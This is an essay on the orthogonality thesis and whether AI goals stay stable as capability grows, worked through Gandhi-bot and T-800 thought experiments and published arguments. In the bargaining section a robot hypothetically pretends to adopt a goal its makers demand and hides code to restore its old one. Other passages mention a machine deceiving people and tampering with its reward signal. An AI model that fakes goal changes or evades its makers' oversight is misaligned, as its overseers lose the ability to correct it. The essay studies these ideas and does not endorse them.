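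In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko (2016) complained that people shift between a version of the thesis that is true but useless and one that is useful but implausible. If the thesis means that powerful agents can have whatever goals powerful agents can have, it is a tautology, and we still have to find out which goals those are. Yudkowsky replied that the listed arguments for the thesis become progressively stronger, and that the later ones, starting with Gandhi's pill, deal specifically with whether goals are stable. This is a fair defence, but it relies on predictions about how agents would behave, which can't be derived from definitions.

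A reader of Armstrong's paper suggested that a machine might be able to improve itself beyond a certain point only if it is good at philosophy, and that anyone that good at philosophy might settle on the same goal. Armstrong called this an extraordinary claim and asked why philosophical ability should have such an effect when mathematical ability presumably would not. The reader thought that philosophers dislike arbitrary choices and might come to see most goals as arbitrary. This is speculation, but it doesn't contradict itself, as it would if the commenter's claim were true by definition.

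### The claims without the word "tautologically"

The commenter's most defensible claim is that other people's goals give an agent no reason to change its own. This is almost true by definition if the agent's highest goal gives no weight to what those people want. Even then, they can indirectly give the agent a reason by taking hostages.

The claim that agents guard their goals also holds, but only as a prediction about agents that care about the future and can foresee what a change to their goals would do.

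The claim that there is no capability threshold is weakened the most. It remains plausible that merely learning what its makers had meant would not change the robot's goals. But the commenter made the broader claim that no level of capability would lead to a fundamental change of goals, which also rules out changes caused by bargains, accidents or anything else that might happen to the robot as it becomes more capable.

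## Would the same argument keep a T-800 from becoming a Gandhi-bot?

Many people expect a murderous robot to reform once it is intelligent enough, though hardly anyone expects a peaceful robot to turn murderous because its makers wanted a murderer. The goal-preservation argument applies equally to both robots. Believers in moral convergence distinguish between them because they think moral truth can change an intelligent machine's goals but its makers' wishes alone cannot.

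If well-meaning people built a killer by mistake and it then reformed, it would be doing both what its makers wanted and what was right, so we couldn't tell which had changed it. The Gandhi-bot's makers want a massacre, so their wishes conflict with morality. A reader who feels sure the robot would spare the village can't also believe that its makers' intention by itself influences its goals.

The table shows what three simple theories predict, assuming that the correct morality forbids massacres. The last column covers the case where pacifists build a T-800 because of a sign error.

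| As machines become more capable, they | Gandhi-bot | T-800 built on purpose | T-800 built by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep their goals | stays peaceful | stays a killer | stays a killer |
| adopt their makers' intention | becomes a killer | stays a killer | becomes peaceful |
| adopt the correct morality | stays peaceful | becomes peaceful | becomes peaceful |

The Gandhi-bot helps us reject the theory about makers' intentions, but the other two theories make the same prediction about it. We can only distinguish them with a case like the T-800. Later in the thread, the commenter asked how anyone could explain to the Terminator, without reprogramming it, that it was really supposed to marry Sarah Connor, the woman it hunts in the first film. The marriage example makes reform sound ridiculous, but someone who believes in moral convergence would ask why a very intelligent Terminator couldn't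 at least work out that it shouldn't kill her.

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The paper gives humans and AI only "a decent chance" of agreeing, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

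### The T-800's own calculation

Suppose a T-800 scores outcomes like this:

U = number of people killed

If the T-800 keeps its goal, it destroys the village of 200 people and scores 200, whereas if it installs the Gandhi-bot's goal, it kills nobody and scores 0. After a tenfold upgrade, the scores are 2,000 and 0. The T-800 refuses to change for the same reason the Gandhi-bot did, and that reason also gets stronger as it becomes more capable.

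The argument about Gandhi's pill works equally well for a murderer offered a pill that would make him gentle. Anyone who thinks the T-800 would reform has to reject the argument's assumption that the robot would judge the change only by the goal it already has.

### Generals and foot soldiers

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reject this argument for machines with general intelligence. They argue that warnings about superintelligent AI rely on two meanings of "intelligence". People who fear that a machine will escape human control are imagining general intelligence, like ours but greater. When they add that the machine could have any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal that the machine never questions.

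An ordinary chess program plays better than any human being and threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and notice, for instance, that people could switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this couldn't go further and consider whether winning at chess was important. A human adult playing against a small child may decide to lose, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it.

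They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But this general still wants to win the war. She revises her instrumental goals, which everyone agrees an intelligent machine would do. A general who asked whether her side ought to be fighting at all would be a better example.

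Müller and Cannon see four ways in which a generally intelligent machine might keep a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but never do so, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so anyone who says a superintelligence would not do so needs a strong argument.

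Häggström responded to all four. A superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals, since it can do any thinking that we can. It would also act on whatever goals it reached, because an AI's goal is what it acts to achieve. He left open how often it would reflect on its final goal. People seem to do this more than other animals, so a cleverer machine might do it more still, but it might also depend on the design. His case depends on his remaining answer, that the machine would rarely or never revise its final goal except as part of a bargain, because it would use that goal to judge the alternatives.

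The two sides also disagreed about which thoughts a machine could have. Müller and Cannon imagined a superintelligent player of the board game Go. Both admirers and critics of such a machine expect it to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing everyone to improve its chances, but nobody seems to expect it to consider that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon thought it was arbitrary to assume that the machine could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

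Häggström replied that being able to consider a statement is different from being able to conclude that it is true. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will prevent it from believing that it is. Similarly, the Go player can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, and the killings wouldn't affect the number of wins, their utility is zero.

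This reply depends on how "better" is defined, as Häggström realised. If it means "better for winning at Go", the machine will never find that mercy is better. He therefore tried definitions that didn't mention the machine's goal. The machine might agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world. It could accept either statement and carry on, because neither concerns Go. Only a moral statement that no intelligent agent could accept and then ignore could stop it.

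Müller and Cannon thought that their opponents could escape their argument by becoming relativists, who say that no goal is better than any other. But they argued that, under relativism, someone who called human extinction a risk could not even discuss the matter with someone who welcomed it. Häggström considered this a straw man, since he doubts moral realism and still discusses ethics almost every day. A person can try hard to stop a T-800 without believing that it has made an intellectual mistake.

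### Learning a vague goal

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) gives a different argument for reform. It starts with the vagueness of goals and does not need moral truths independent of what everyone wants. A machine that maximises paperclips has to know whether staples count, and whether a clip only 20 nanometres long does. If a paperclip has to be useful for holding paper, the machine has a reason to leave some paper in the world and some people to use it. No programmer could settle all such questions in advance, so the machine must learn the details of its goal.

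Learning a final goal seems impossible, because the machine needs a standard of correctness to learn, and that standard would then appear to be its real final goal. The commenter argued in much the same way that an agent can't want to change its highest goal. Petersen suggests coherence as the standard, meaning how well the machine's beliefs, plans and possible versions of its goal fit together. He thinks it is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to count as a goal.

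His human example is Scrooge, Dickens's miser, who comes to value good cheer more than money. Even if we say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and only learned a better way to get it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hardly different from adopting a new goal.

Petersen then tries to extend the argument from the machine's own goal to everyone's. A coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves, since they will carry out its plans. A machine that can copy itself will find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that continues its work. It will also find no sharp line between itself and the people who began that work, so it will learn what its goal is partly by asking why its designers wanted paperclips. The designers' aims grew out of other people's aims, so the machine ends up trying to fit everybody's goals together. Petersen thinks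 this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

Petersen considers a mad scientist who wants revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store, and builds a machine to turn everyone and everything into paperclips. Her position is like that of the T-800's makers. The machine would take her wishes into account, but only along with those of everyone else, including her victims. So in Petersen's theory, the makers' intention would have some influence on the T-800, but too little to doom the village, and a T-800 that reasoned this way would reform.

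The argument's weakest step is from blurred lines between selves to shared goals. No sharp line separates a hill from the plain around it, but a walker can still tell whether he is at the top. A T-800 might likewise accept that it is remotely connected to the villagers and still give their wishes very little weight. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. Petersen hopes that a superintelligence's beliefs about selves and copies would rule this out.

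Petersen makes an exception for goals so simple that the machine doesn't have to learn them. A T-800 with orders to "defeat the enemy" would have a lot to learn, such as whether a prisoner is still an enemy and whether victory includes a lasting peace. It would have much less to learn if its goal were just a number of deaths. It might have to decide whether a frozen body counts as dead, but it would kill the villagers whichever way it decided.

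He estimates a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because his argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. He lists five that he thinks Bostrom should accept and adds one of his own. For example, if the six claims were independent and each were 82% likely, the chance that all were true would be 0.82^6, or about 30%.

Some defenders of moral convergence use a simpler version of the argument. Suppose a superintelligence had appeared in the nineteenth century with instructions to maximise humanity's long-term productivity. Its makers might have expected it to approve of slavery, but by studying what "productivity for humanity" involves, it might have discovered that people need to be free. This is plausible, but the argument works only if the instruction refers to something that needs investigating. A T-800 told to kill the guilty might investigate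 and find no one in the village guilty, but one told to kill everybody there would have nothing like that to investigate.

### Moral truths and mathematical truths

Moral realists can also argue from the machine's general ability to find things out. A T-800 capable of conquering the world would presumably know calculus and that there are no married bachelors. If it can discover these truths by thinking, without observation, it ought to be able to discover moral truths in the same way.

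One essayist who argues like this gives moral realism a probability of about 85% and the orthogonality thesis about 50%. If the thesis can be false only when moral realism is true, the implied probability that machines would find and follow the moral truth, given that there is one, is 0.50 / 0.85, or about 59%. So the essayist doubts this step more than moral realism itself.

Clever psychopaths are an obvious difficulty. The essayist answers that psychopaths may have overlooked a complicated argument for caring about others, or may lack the willpower to act on it, and that a fully rational machine would have neither problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it strange that a paperclip machine would master human moral philosophy to deceive us but never use it to question its own instructions. He admits a machine could behave this way but denies that it is obvious.

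Much of the argument about reason and goals concerns a man, imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. If a rational mind would see that the day makes no difference, perhaps it would also see that paperclips are not worth pursuing.

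Bostrom replied that Parfit's man may be irrational in some sense and still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. Petersen doubts that such a man could plan so well, and borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Someone who has to work against her own future decisions in this way is not a good planner.

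But Hortense's trouble comes from the conflict between her goals at different times, and the T-800 has no such conflict. It wants people dead every day, so it never has to hire thugs against itself. To criticise its goal, we have to say that killing people is wrong, and then we again have to ask why that would motivate the T-800.

A reader sympathetic to Parfit made a different objection to the essay, comparing possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres. Reasoning makes our beliefs more coherent, which moves us towards a centre near where we started. If nothing distinguishes the true centre, a mind that starts far from it may never reach it, however well it reasons. The essayist thought that reasoning could also give us new insights, as when someone who saw nothing wrong with Parfit's man comes to see that the man's indifference is absurd. If the reader is right, a T-800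 could reason its way to a consistent philosophy of killing even if moral realism is true.

The comparison with mathematics has another weakness. Arbital considers the objection that if intelligent minds can have any goal, some should believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but it finds an important difference between having a goal and making an arithmetic mistake. A T-800 that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would load two magazines, then two more, and set off for a battle that needed five, whereas wanting to kill would not cause such failures.

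### From knowing to caring

Suppose that the T-800 does discover a moral truth, for example that it ought to spare the village. It still has to act on what it knows. Häggström lists three things that must all be true if a superintelligence is bound to follow objective morality:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any such agent that knows it is compelled to act on it.

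He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute every part of it, and he is sceptical himself, but he admits that it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon. It would also expose some circularity in his answer to Lindenfors. He argues there that a machine which gave up paperclips for ecosystems could never have had paperclips as its final goal, but this assumes that a stable final goal of that kind is possible, which the Tall Order denies.

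Müller and Cannon defend the link between knowledge and action by appealing to a tradition, which includes Kant, that holds that anyone who really knows an action is right has some motivation to do it. David Hume thought that beliefs could never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, the T-800 could know everything about why killing is wrong and still be unmoved, because it has no desire to do right.

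Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because even if moral beliefs can motivate, a stronger desire may outweigh them. Suppose the T-800 gains one point for each person it kills and loses a quarter of a point for knowing that the killing is wrong. Killing all 200 villagers then scores 200 − 50 = 150 and sparing them scores 0, so the robot attacks. It would spare them only if its moral knowledge took away more than one point per killing. Moral convergence therefore requires moral beliefs to motivate strongly enough to outweigh a machine's other desires.

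Bostrom adds that a very intelligent machine might never acquire the beliefs that motivate action, or might have a mind so alien that it contained nothing we would call a belief or a desire. He allows that some moral facts may necessarily motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

Defenders of moral convergence may say that such a machine isn't really intelligent. Arbital's example of a paperclip maximiser tests this reply. The machine predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about right and wrong. It has no false beliefs about our moral discussions and no gap in its knowledge that would ever surprise it. It chooses its actions by calculating how many paperclips each would produce, which is an ordinary factual question, and not by considering what is right.

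A T-800 could work in the same way. It could predict that the villagers would plead for their children, which arguments they would use and which of those would persuade a human soldier, and then use these predictions to hunt the villagers. They would be in the same danger even if we said that the T-800 doesn't truly understand the word "wrong", since anyone who did would stop. That claim can't be refuted if stopping is part of what "truly understand" means.

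Moral internalism is the view that moral judgement and motivation go together. According to Arbital, its usual modern form makes a fairly modest claim, that when I call something right, part of what I mean is that it motivates me. A T-800 that never calls anything right is consistent with this. The claim that the T-800 would reform requires the much stronger doctrine that what is right must motivate every mind that knows about it, which Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism".

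Even if the stronger doctrine were true, a T-800 might avoid reform by not learning too much about ethics. If it suspected that a complete understanding of the subject would make it a pacifist, its present goal would give it a reason to stay away, just as Gandhi stays away from the pill. But it would have to suspect this before it had learned too much, and it might need to know a lot about people's morals to fight them.

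### What the two sides disagree about

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a newer argument against the orthogonality thesis that doesn't rely on moral truth. Language models learn facts and values together, from the same text. Suppose a very intelligent model planning a paperclip factory discovers a technique that could turn living tissue into paperclips. According to the paper, nothing in the model's training would make using the technique on people a plausible next step, except perhaps the commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. The model chooses each step partly by the norms of usefulness and ethics it learned along with chemistry.

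This is a reason to think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a T-800. It is a weaker reason to think a T-800 would reform, since a model that learned from killers' writings would presumably absorb their norms too. The experiments on emergent misalignment also showed that even after a model had learned both, a little further training could push its values a long way in the wrong direction.

The main disagreement is about whether a T-800 could understand people as well as any mind could, consider every moral argument, make no factual mistakes, and still destroy the village. Arbital imagines aliens who offer us a fortune for each paperclip. We would have no special difficulty in working out how to make the paperclips, so Arbital sees no reason why an agent that wanted them for their own sake should find it any harder. Moral convergence is more than a matter of definition only if such an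 agent, or a T-800, must have some blind spot that also makes it worse at science or strategy, and defenders of convergence haven't said what the T-800 would be worse at.

At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures an agent's final goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only at the correct morality if the Tall Order is right. Between these positions, there might be a moderate number of resting places, each attracting the goals that started near it. The Gandhi-bot might then settle close to where it began, while the T-800 drifted to a goal that was neither murderous nor kind.

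Moral convergence might not be good for the village either. Müller and Cannon concede that a superintelligence might have arguments for thinking that human extinction was ethically best. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which considers what would happen if the correct morality were simply to maximise pleasure. A machine that followed it would convert as much matter as possible into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best material for that. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and letting the other hundred billion galaxies be converted. A Gandhi-bot that discovered this morality and felt compelled to follow it might kill the villagers, whatever its makers had wanted.

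## When could gaining capability change an agent's goals?

The commenter who denied that there was a capability threshold conceded in the same thread that a program might botch its early attempts to rewrite itself. That concession implies a threshold below which an agent's goals can drift and above which they are locked.

Loosemore's defender asked why a goal should be harder to preserve than any other part of a program. The commenter replied that we should consider only the machines that become superintelligent, which must have kept or recovered their abilities but not necessarily their goals.

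Suppose a thousand copies of the Gandhi-bot each rewrite themselves ten times. Each rewrite has a 10% chance of damaging the robot's planning and, independently, a 10% chance of damaging its goal. The copies that can no longer plan drop out, which leaves 1,000 × 0.9^10, or about 349. Only about 122 of these still have the original goal, so the other 227 are capable robots with a different goal. A later version may notice and repair bad planning because its plans fail, but a damaged goal won't cause such failures.

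Most such accidents would not produce a T-800, because few of the many ways to damage a goal lead to a definite new purpose. The Gandhi-bot is unusual because its goal differs by only one sign from the goal its makers intended, so an error that flipped that sign would turn it into the machine they wanted.

### Small errors of choice

The commenter's locked state resembles that of the ideal agents in the theorem, which keep their goals because they always find the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that fall slightly short of this ideal. Such an agent might choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs, or discount the future too steeply. Of these flaws, only choosing worse actions leads to losses that can grow over time.

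An agent of this kind may pick any action whose value is within a small amount, ε, of the best one:

value of the chosen action ≥ value of the best action − ε

With a discount factor of γ, a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) as much at the start. The agent can therefore accept a change that looks trivial now and costs a great deal later. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the best possible future is worth 1/(1 − γ), and no loss can exceed that:

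worst loss at step t = the smaller of ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ)

Suppose the Gandhi-bot discounts future lives by a factor of 0.9 a day and overlooks any difference smaller than one life. It considers a faster processor that would turn it into a T-800 in 51 days, when it would destroy a village of 200 people. The robot scores this at −200 × 0.9^51, or about −0.93. An ideal robot would refuse the processor because −0.93 is less than 0. The slightly careless Gandhi-bot might accept it because the discounted loss is smaller than one life, and all 200 people would die 51 days later.

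By contrast, a robot that has a slightly wrong utility function but always chooses perfectly will never adopt a change that looks worse by that function, so it has no reason to make the error bigger. The table applies the formulas of Tětek and colleagues to an error of 0.01 for each kind of shortcoming. With γ = 0.9, the best possible future is worth 10.

| Shortcoming | Worst loss at step 1 | At step 30 | At step 67 |
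|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | 0.01 | 0.21 | 10 |
| Wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Imperfect choice causes the smallest loss at first but can eventually lead to a total loss. The loss from discounting too steeply, which the table omits, doesn't grow.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every careless agent will do so badly. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way and that no human can correct it. The decline also depends heavily on discounting. With γ = 0.99, it would take more than 900 steps to lose everything, and if the agent barely discounted, its losses would hardly grow. But designers may have to make a machine discount because the distant future is too hard to calculate.

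Greater capability gives limited protection. At γ = 0.9, making the agent's errors ten times smaller delays the total loss by only about 22 steps, and a faster machine might get through those steps sooner. So in this model, no level of capability short of perfection guarantees that the goal is safe. An agent that knew it was careless might be more reluctant to change itself, but as Tětek and colleagues point out, its reasoning about its errors would be prone to the same errors.

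The agents in this model replace their whole way of choosing actions, so their original goal may stop affecting what they do. In the worst case, an agent does as badly as possible by its original standard, so a robot whose goal was to minimize deaths would behave like a T-800. But that would require its mistakes to consistently favor killing, and ordinary carelessness would more often produce a robot that was incompetent at everything.

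### Trusting a cleverer successor

A cautious robot might refuse any upgrade it could not prove safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* that this policy has its own difficulty. They studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve further ones in turn, so that the same goal repeats like the pattern on a tiled floor.

Suppose that the Gandhi-bot wants to build a cleverer successor. It can't list everything the successor will do and check each item, because if it could work all that out, it would hardly need the successor. It has to rely on a general argument:

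1. The successor acts only when it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does is safe.

The second line causes the trouble. If the successor uses the same rules of proof as the robot, the robot is vouching for its own rules. This sounds harmless, but the mathematician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that no consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can vouch for itself in general. To see why, consider this sentence, L:

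L: If the robot's rules can prove L, then destroying the village is safe.

Suppose the robot's rules can prove L. They can then also prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. From these two results, the rules can prove that destroying the village is safe, and the robot believes whatever its rules prove. The robot has therefore shown that *if* its rules can prove L, destroying the village is safe. This statement is L itself, so the robot has now proved L. It follows that destroying the village is safe, without supposing anything. The same argument works for any other conclusion, so a robot that trusts its own proofs without restriction can prove anything.

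A robot can vouch for rules weaker than its own. But then each successor has weaker rules than the one before, and after enough generations the rules are too weak to be useful. One reader compared this to telomeres, the caps on our chromosomes, which get shorter as cells divide.

The robot could instead stop upgrading itself, or upgrade without a proof. Only the second option puts its goal at risk, and even then Löb's theorem gives no reason to expect the goal to change in any particular direction. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a defender of the work said that most of it aimed to stop self-modification from forcing drastic changes on an agent, such as a change in its goals. Another comment stressed that the paper did not predict that the difficulty would block AI.

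Several readers doubted that the problem mattered in practice. One observed that almost all learning is self-modification, and that AI programs already do it all the time. Another pointed out that evolution produced humans, who seem to manage without such proofs. The reply was that evolution never needed extremely high reliability. This is a fair answer if a machine rewrites itself very often. For a machine to have a 99% chance of keeping its goal through a million rewrites, the risk of losing it each time must be only about one in a hundred million.

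Most real agents would settle for a high probability instead of a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but that he didn't show that such agents would keep their properties. A participant in the 2013 discussion likewise thought that probabilities weakened the proofs that trust was impossible but didn't prove that it was possible. As an example of what might go wrong, the participant described an agent that accepts $10 to be destroyed because it can't establish that its own future decisions will do any good.

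MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent versions of itself. A decade later, Demski and colleagues sketched some basic positive results on this problem for agents that maximise expected utility.

More capability doesn't clearly make it easier or harder for the robot to check a successor's goals. A smarter robot is better at checking, but the successor it wants to build is smarter too, so the size of each increase in capability probably matters more than the level reached. If the robot misjudges a successor, the new goal could be almost anything, and is unlikely to match a T-800's.

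### When the goal no longer refers to anything

Even a robot that never chooses wrongly may discover that its goal was based on a false picture of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers a machine that has learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its program defines by the movement of atoms. The machine then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. It faces an ontological crisis because its goal belongs to an ontology, or model of what exists, that it no longer uses.

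Ontological crises pose a difficulty for the argument that agents preserve their goals. In such a crisis, the agent's present goal gives no score, so the agent can't use it to choose a replacement.

de Blanc proposed translating the old goal into the new model. For each state in the new model, the machine works out which old states it might correspond to, and with what probability. It then averages the old scores:

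new utility of a state = sum over old states of (probability that it matches the old state × old utility)

He tried this on an agent that wants to be at the right-hand end of a corridor and believes the corridor has four places to stand, then learns that it has five. A computer program looked for the translation that let the old and new models predict each other's behaviour as well as possible. It matched the left end with the left end and the right end with the right end, and divided the new middle place almost equally between the two old ones. Every other place got a utility of 0 and the right-hand end got 1, so the agent would still go there.

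A different goal would have translated less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to be in the third of the four places, the same translation would give the fourth of the five places a utility of 1 and the middle place, which was not in the agent's original model, a utility of about 0.5.

The program also found several translations that it couldn't improve by small changes, and de Blanc reported the best result from ten runs. He admitted that the method was improvised, worked only for one class of models, and would need too much computing for large ones. A machine with a model of the whole world might get a different translation depending on where its search started.

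The Gandhi-bot's goal depends on what counts as killing a person. Suppose it thinks of people as living bodies, then learns enough neuroscience to replace this idea with two others, bodies and the patterns of information in brains. Its makers offer to scan all 200 villagers into a computer, which would destroy their bodies. The plan scores −200 if a person is a body and 0 if a person is a pattern. If the robot translates its old goal into the new concepts by giving each reading a probability of one half, the plan scores −100. A robot that settled on patterns would allow the scanning and still consider itself a pacifist.

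The robot would not have become a T-800, which wants people dead. An average of old scores can't fall outside their range, so de Blanc's method may blur a goal but won't reverse it unless the method matches the wrong states. More plausibly, the robot might protect the wrong things. It might also be left with nothing to protect, like the machine in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) that wants to send as many souls as possible to heaven and then finds out that heaven doesn't exist.

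Bostrom describes an agent in this position as changing how it represents its goal to carry the goal over to the new model. That seems right for the corridor case, where one translation is obviously best. In the scanning case, no translation is obviously best and the old goal doesn't determine which one to use, so it is hard to insist that the robot has the same goal afterwards.

Greater capability makes such crises more likely, at least until the machine's picture of the world stabilizes. This mechanism comes about as close as any of them to having a real threshold, because the robot's goal could change when it became clever enough to make a particular discovery. But the discovery would be about brains or physics, and what the makers had wanted would have no special influence on the resulting goal.

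Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the machine's sensors detect, which stays meaningful whatever the machine believes. De Blanc disliked this solution because people want changes in the world, and a machine that works for a signal may tamper with it. He preferred that programmers, before switching the machine on, translate the goal into every model it might come to use. They would then need some idea of what those models might be.

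### Bargains and threats

An agent with a perfectly clear goal might still give it up as part of a deal. Häggström, who defended goal preservation against Müller and Cannon, had made an exception for bargains, and his paper with Miller and Yampolskiy explains when an agent would accept one. Miller and colleagues give three conditions:

1. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes.
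2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can see at least part of its utility function.

An agent can sometimes meet the first condition because other people respond to its goal itself, not just to its behaviour. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will destroy everything you value unless he sees your utility function change. If nobody responds to the goal itself, the agent could apparently keep it and just behave in whatever way serves it best.

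The makers who took hostages put the Gandhi-bot in the same position. If they hold 1,000 people this time, refusing scores −1,000. Becoming a T-800 and destroying only the village of 200 scores −200, so the robot accepts. Its terminal goal changes completely to the T-800's because accepting scores better under its old goal.

The robot would rather pretend to adopt the new goal. If its makers have a probability p of noticing the pretence and killing the hostages, pretending scores −1,000 × p, which is better than −200 whenever p is below 20%. The robot might also install the new goal along with a hidden program to restore the old one an hour later. Miller and colleagues expect a changed agent to look for such programs, since it would no longer want its old goal back.

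Greater capability can make such bargains more or less likely, depending on how powerful everyone else is. A weak robot may not be able to understand the offer or rewrite itself. A stronger one can do both, but it would also be more dangerous as a T-800. If it would kill 2,000 people after the change, accepting scores −2,000, so it refuses. A robot powerful enough to rescue the hostages doesn't need to bargain. Miller and colleagues think that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably leave its goal alone.

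A far-sighted robot might change its goal before anyone threatened it. Suppose its makers will certainly take hostages if they expect it to give in, and 200 people will die as a result. The robot could publicly add a second goal, never to give in to blackmail, that outweighs its concern for the hostages. If that leaves only a 10% chance that the makers will go ahead anyway and kill 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths falls from 200 to 100, so the change is worth making. If the chance is above 20%, it isn't. The robot would still be a pacifist after the change, but a more stubborn one, and some people might die because of that.

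Other bargains lead to stranger goals. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies, so it visibly changes its utility function to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal very well because they are still paperclips. Similarly, a Gandhi-bot with enemies might make itself hate hospitals so that they would build them.

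A series of bargains can also reverse a goal when no single bargain would. In another of the paper's stories, a paperclip maximiser agrees with a thumbtack maximiser that both will value the two things equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. After two voluntary changes, the first machine wants as few paperclips as possible.

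The same could happen to the Gandhi-bot. Suppose that 50 people will die if it works alone, but only 10 if it makes an alliance with a mining robot. To win its ally's trust it adopts a shared goal:

U₂ = tonnes of ore − people killed

Then a stronger machine demands that both robots adopt a third goal:

U₃ = tonnes of ore + people killed

If they refuse, 100 people will die in a war and nobody will mine anything. If they accept, 200 people will die and the robots will produce 500 tonnes of ore. Refusing scores −100 under U₂ and accepting scores 500 − 200 = 300, so they accept. The original Gandhi-bot would have compared −100 with −200 and refused. The Gandhi-bot now gains a point for every person killed, though it made both changes willingly.

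Miller and colleagues suggest that when the robot first adopts U₂, it can add a huge penalty for any later change that it would have rejected under its original goal. It would then turn down the stronger machine. A more capable robot would be more likely to see the danger and take this precaution, so in this case greater foresight protects the goal, as the commenter expected.

Competition could gradually change even a careful agent's goal. Miller and colleagues imagine many machines with the same technology, each of which will die if it falls slightly behind. The machines prefer allies that care more about their allies. If one machine puts 50% of its utility function's weight on loyalty, a rival can attract more allies by offering 51%, and another by offering 52%. Unless the machines agree on a limit, the survivors will end up with almost all the weight on whatever helps them influence others.

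Under these conditions the machines might converge on nearly the same goal, though Miller and colleagues call this only a possibility. There may be no single best goal, for example if aggressive machines prosper among passive ones but ruin each other. A Gandhi-bot in this contest would probably keep a little of its pacifism, because it would have protected some at each step. It would kill when survival required it, but unlike a T-800, it would have no interest in killing for its own sake.

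They conclude that goals can depend on intelligence, because a cleverer agent understands bargaining better and will make different changes to its goals. They present this as a counterexample to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept the weaker form, which requires only that some suitable environment exists for each combination.

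### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom had already listed four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. In one, the agent wants to make a good impression on others that can see its goals, which covers most of the bargains above. In another, others have preferences about what the agent should want. Suppose a donor promises the Gandhi-bot a hospital that will save 300 lives if it learns to love opera for its own sake. The robot would gain a final goal and remain a pacifist, provided it made sure opera never counted for more than people. A donor who wanted the robot to become a killer would have to offer to save more lives than it would then take, and that number would rise with the robot's capability.

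An agent can also have reason to simplify a goal because storing it takes up memory. Suppose that part of the Gandhi-bot's utility function deals with people living on the Moon. The robot thinks there is one chance in a billion that this part will ever make a difference, and that it would then save 100 lives, so keeping it saves an expected 0.0000001 lives. If the same memory could hold medical data that would save an expected 0.001 lives, the robot deletes the Moon clause. If people later settle on the Moon, the robot won't object to their deaths, but it won't try to kill them either. A more capable machine would usually have memory to spare, so it would delete parts of its goals for this reason less often.

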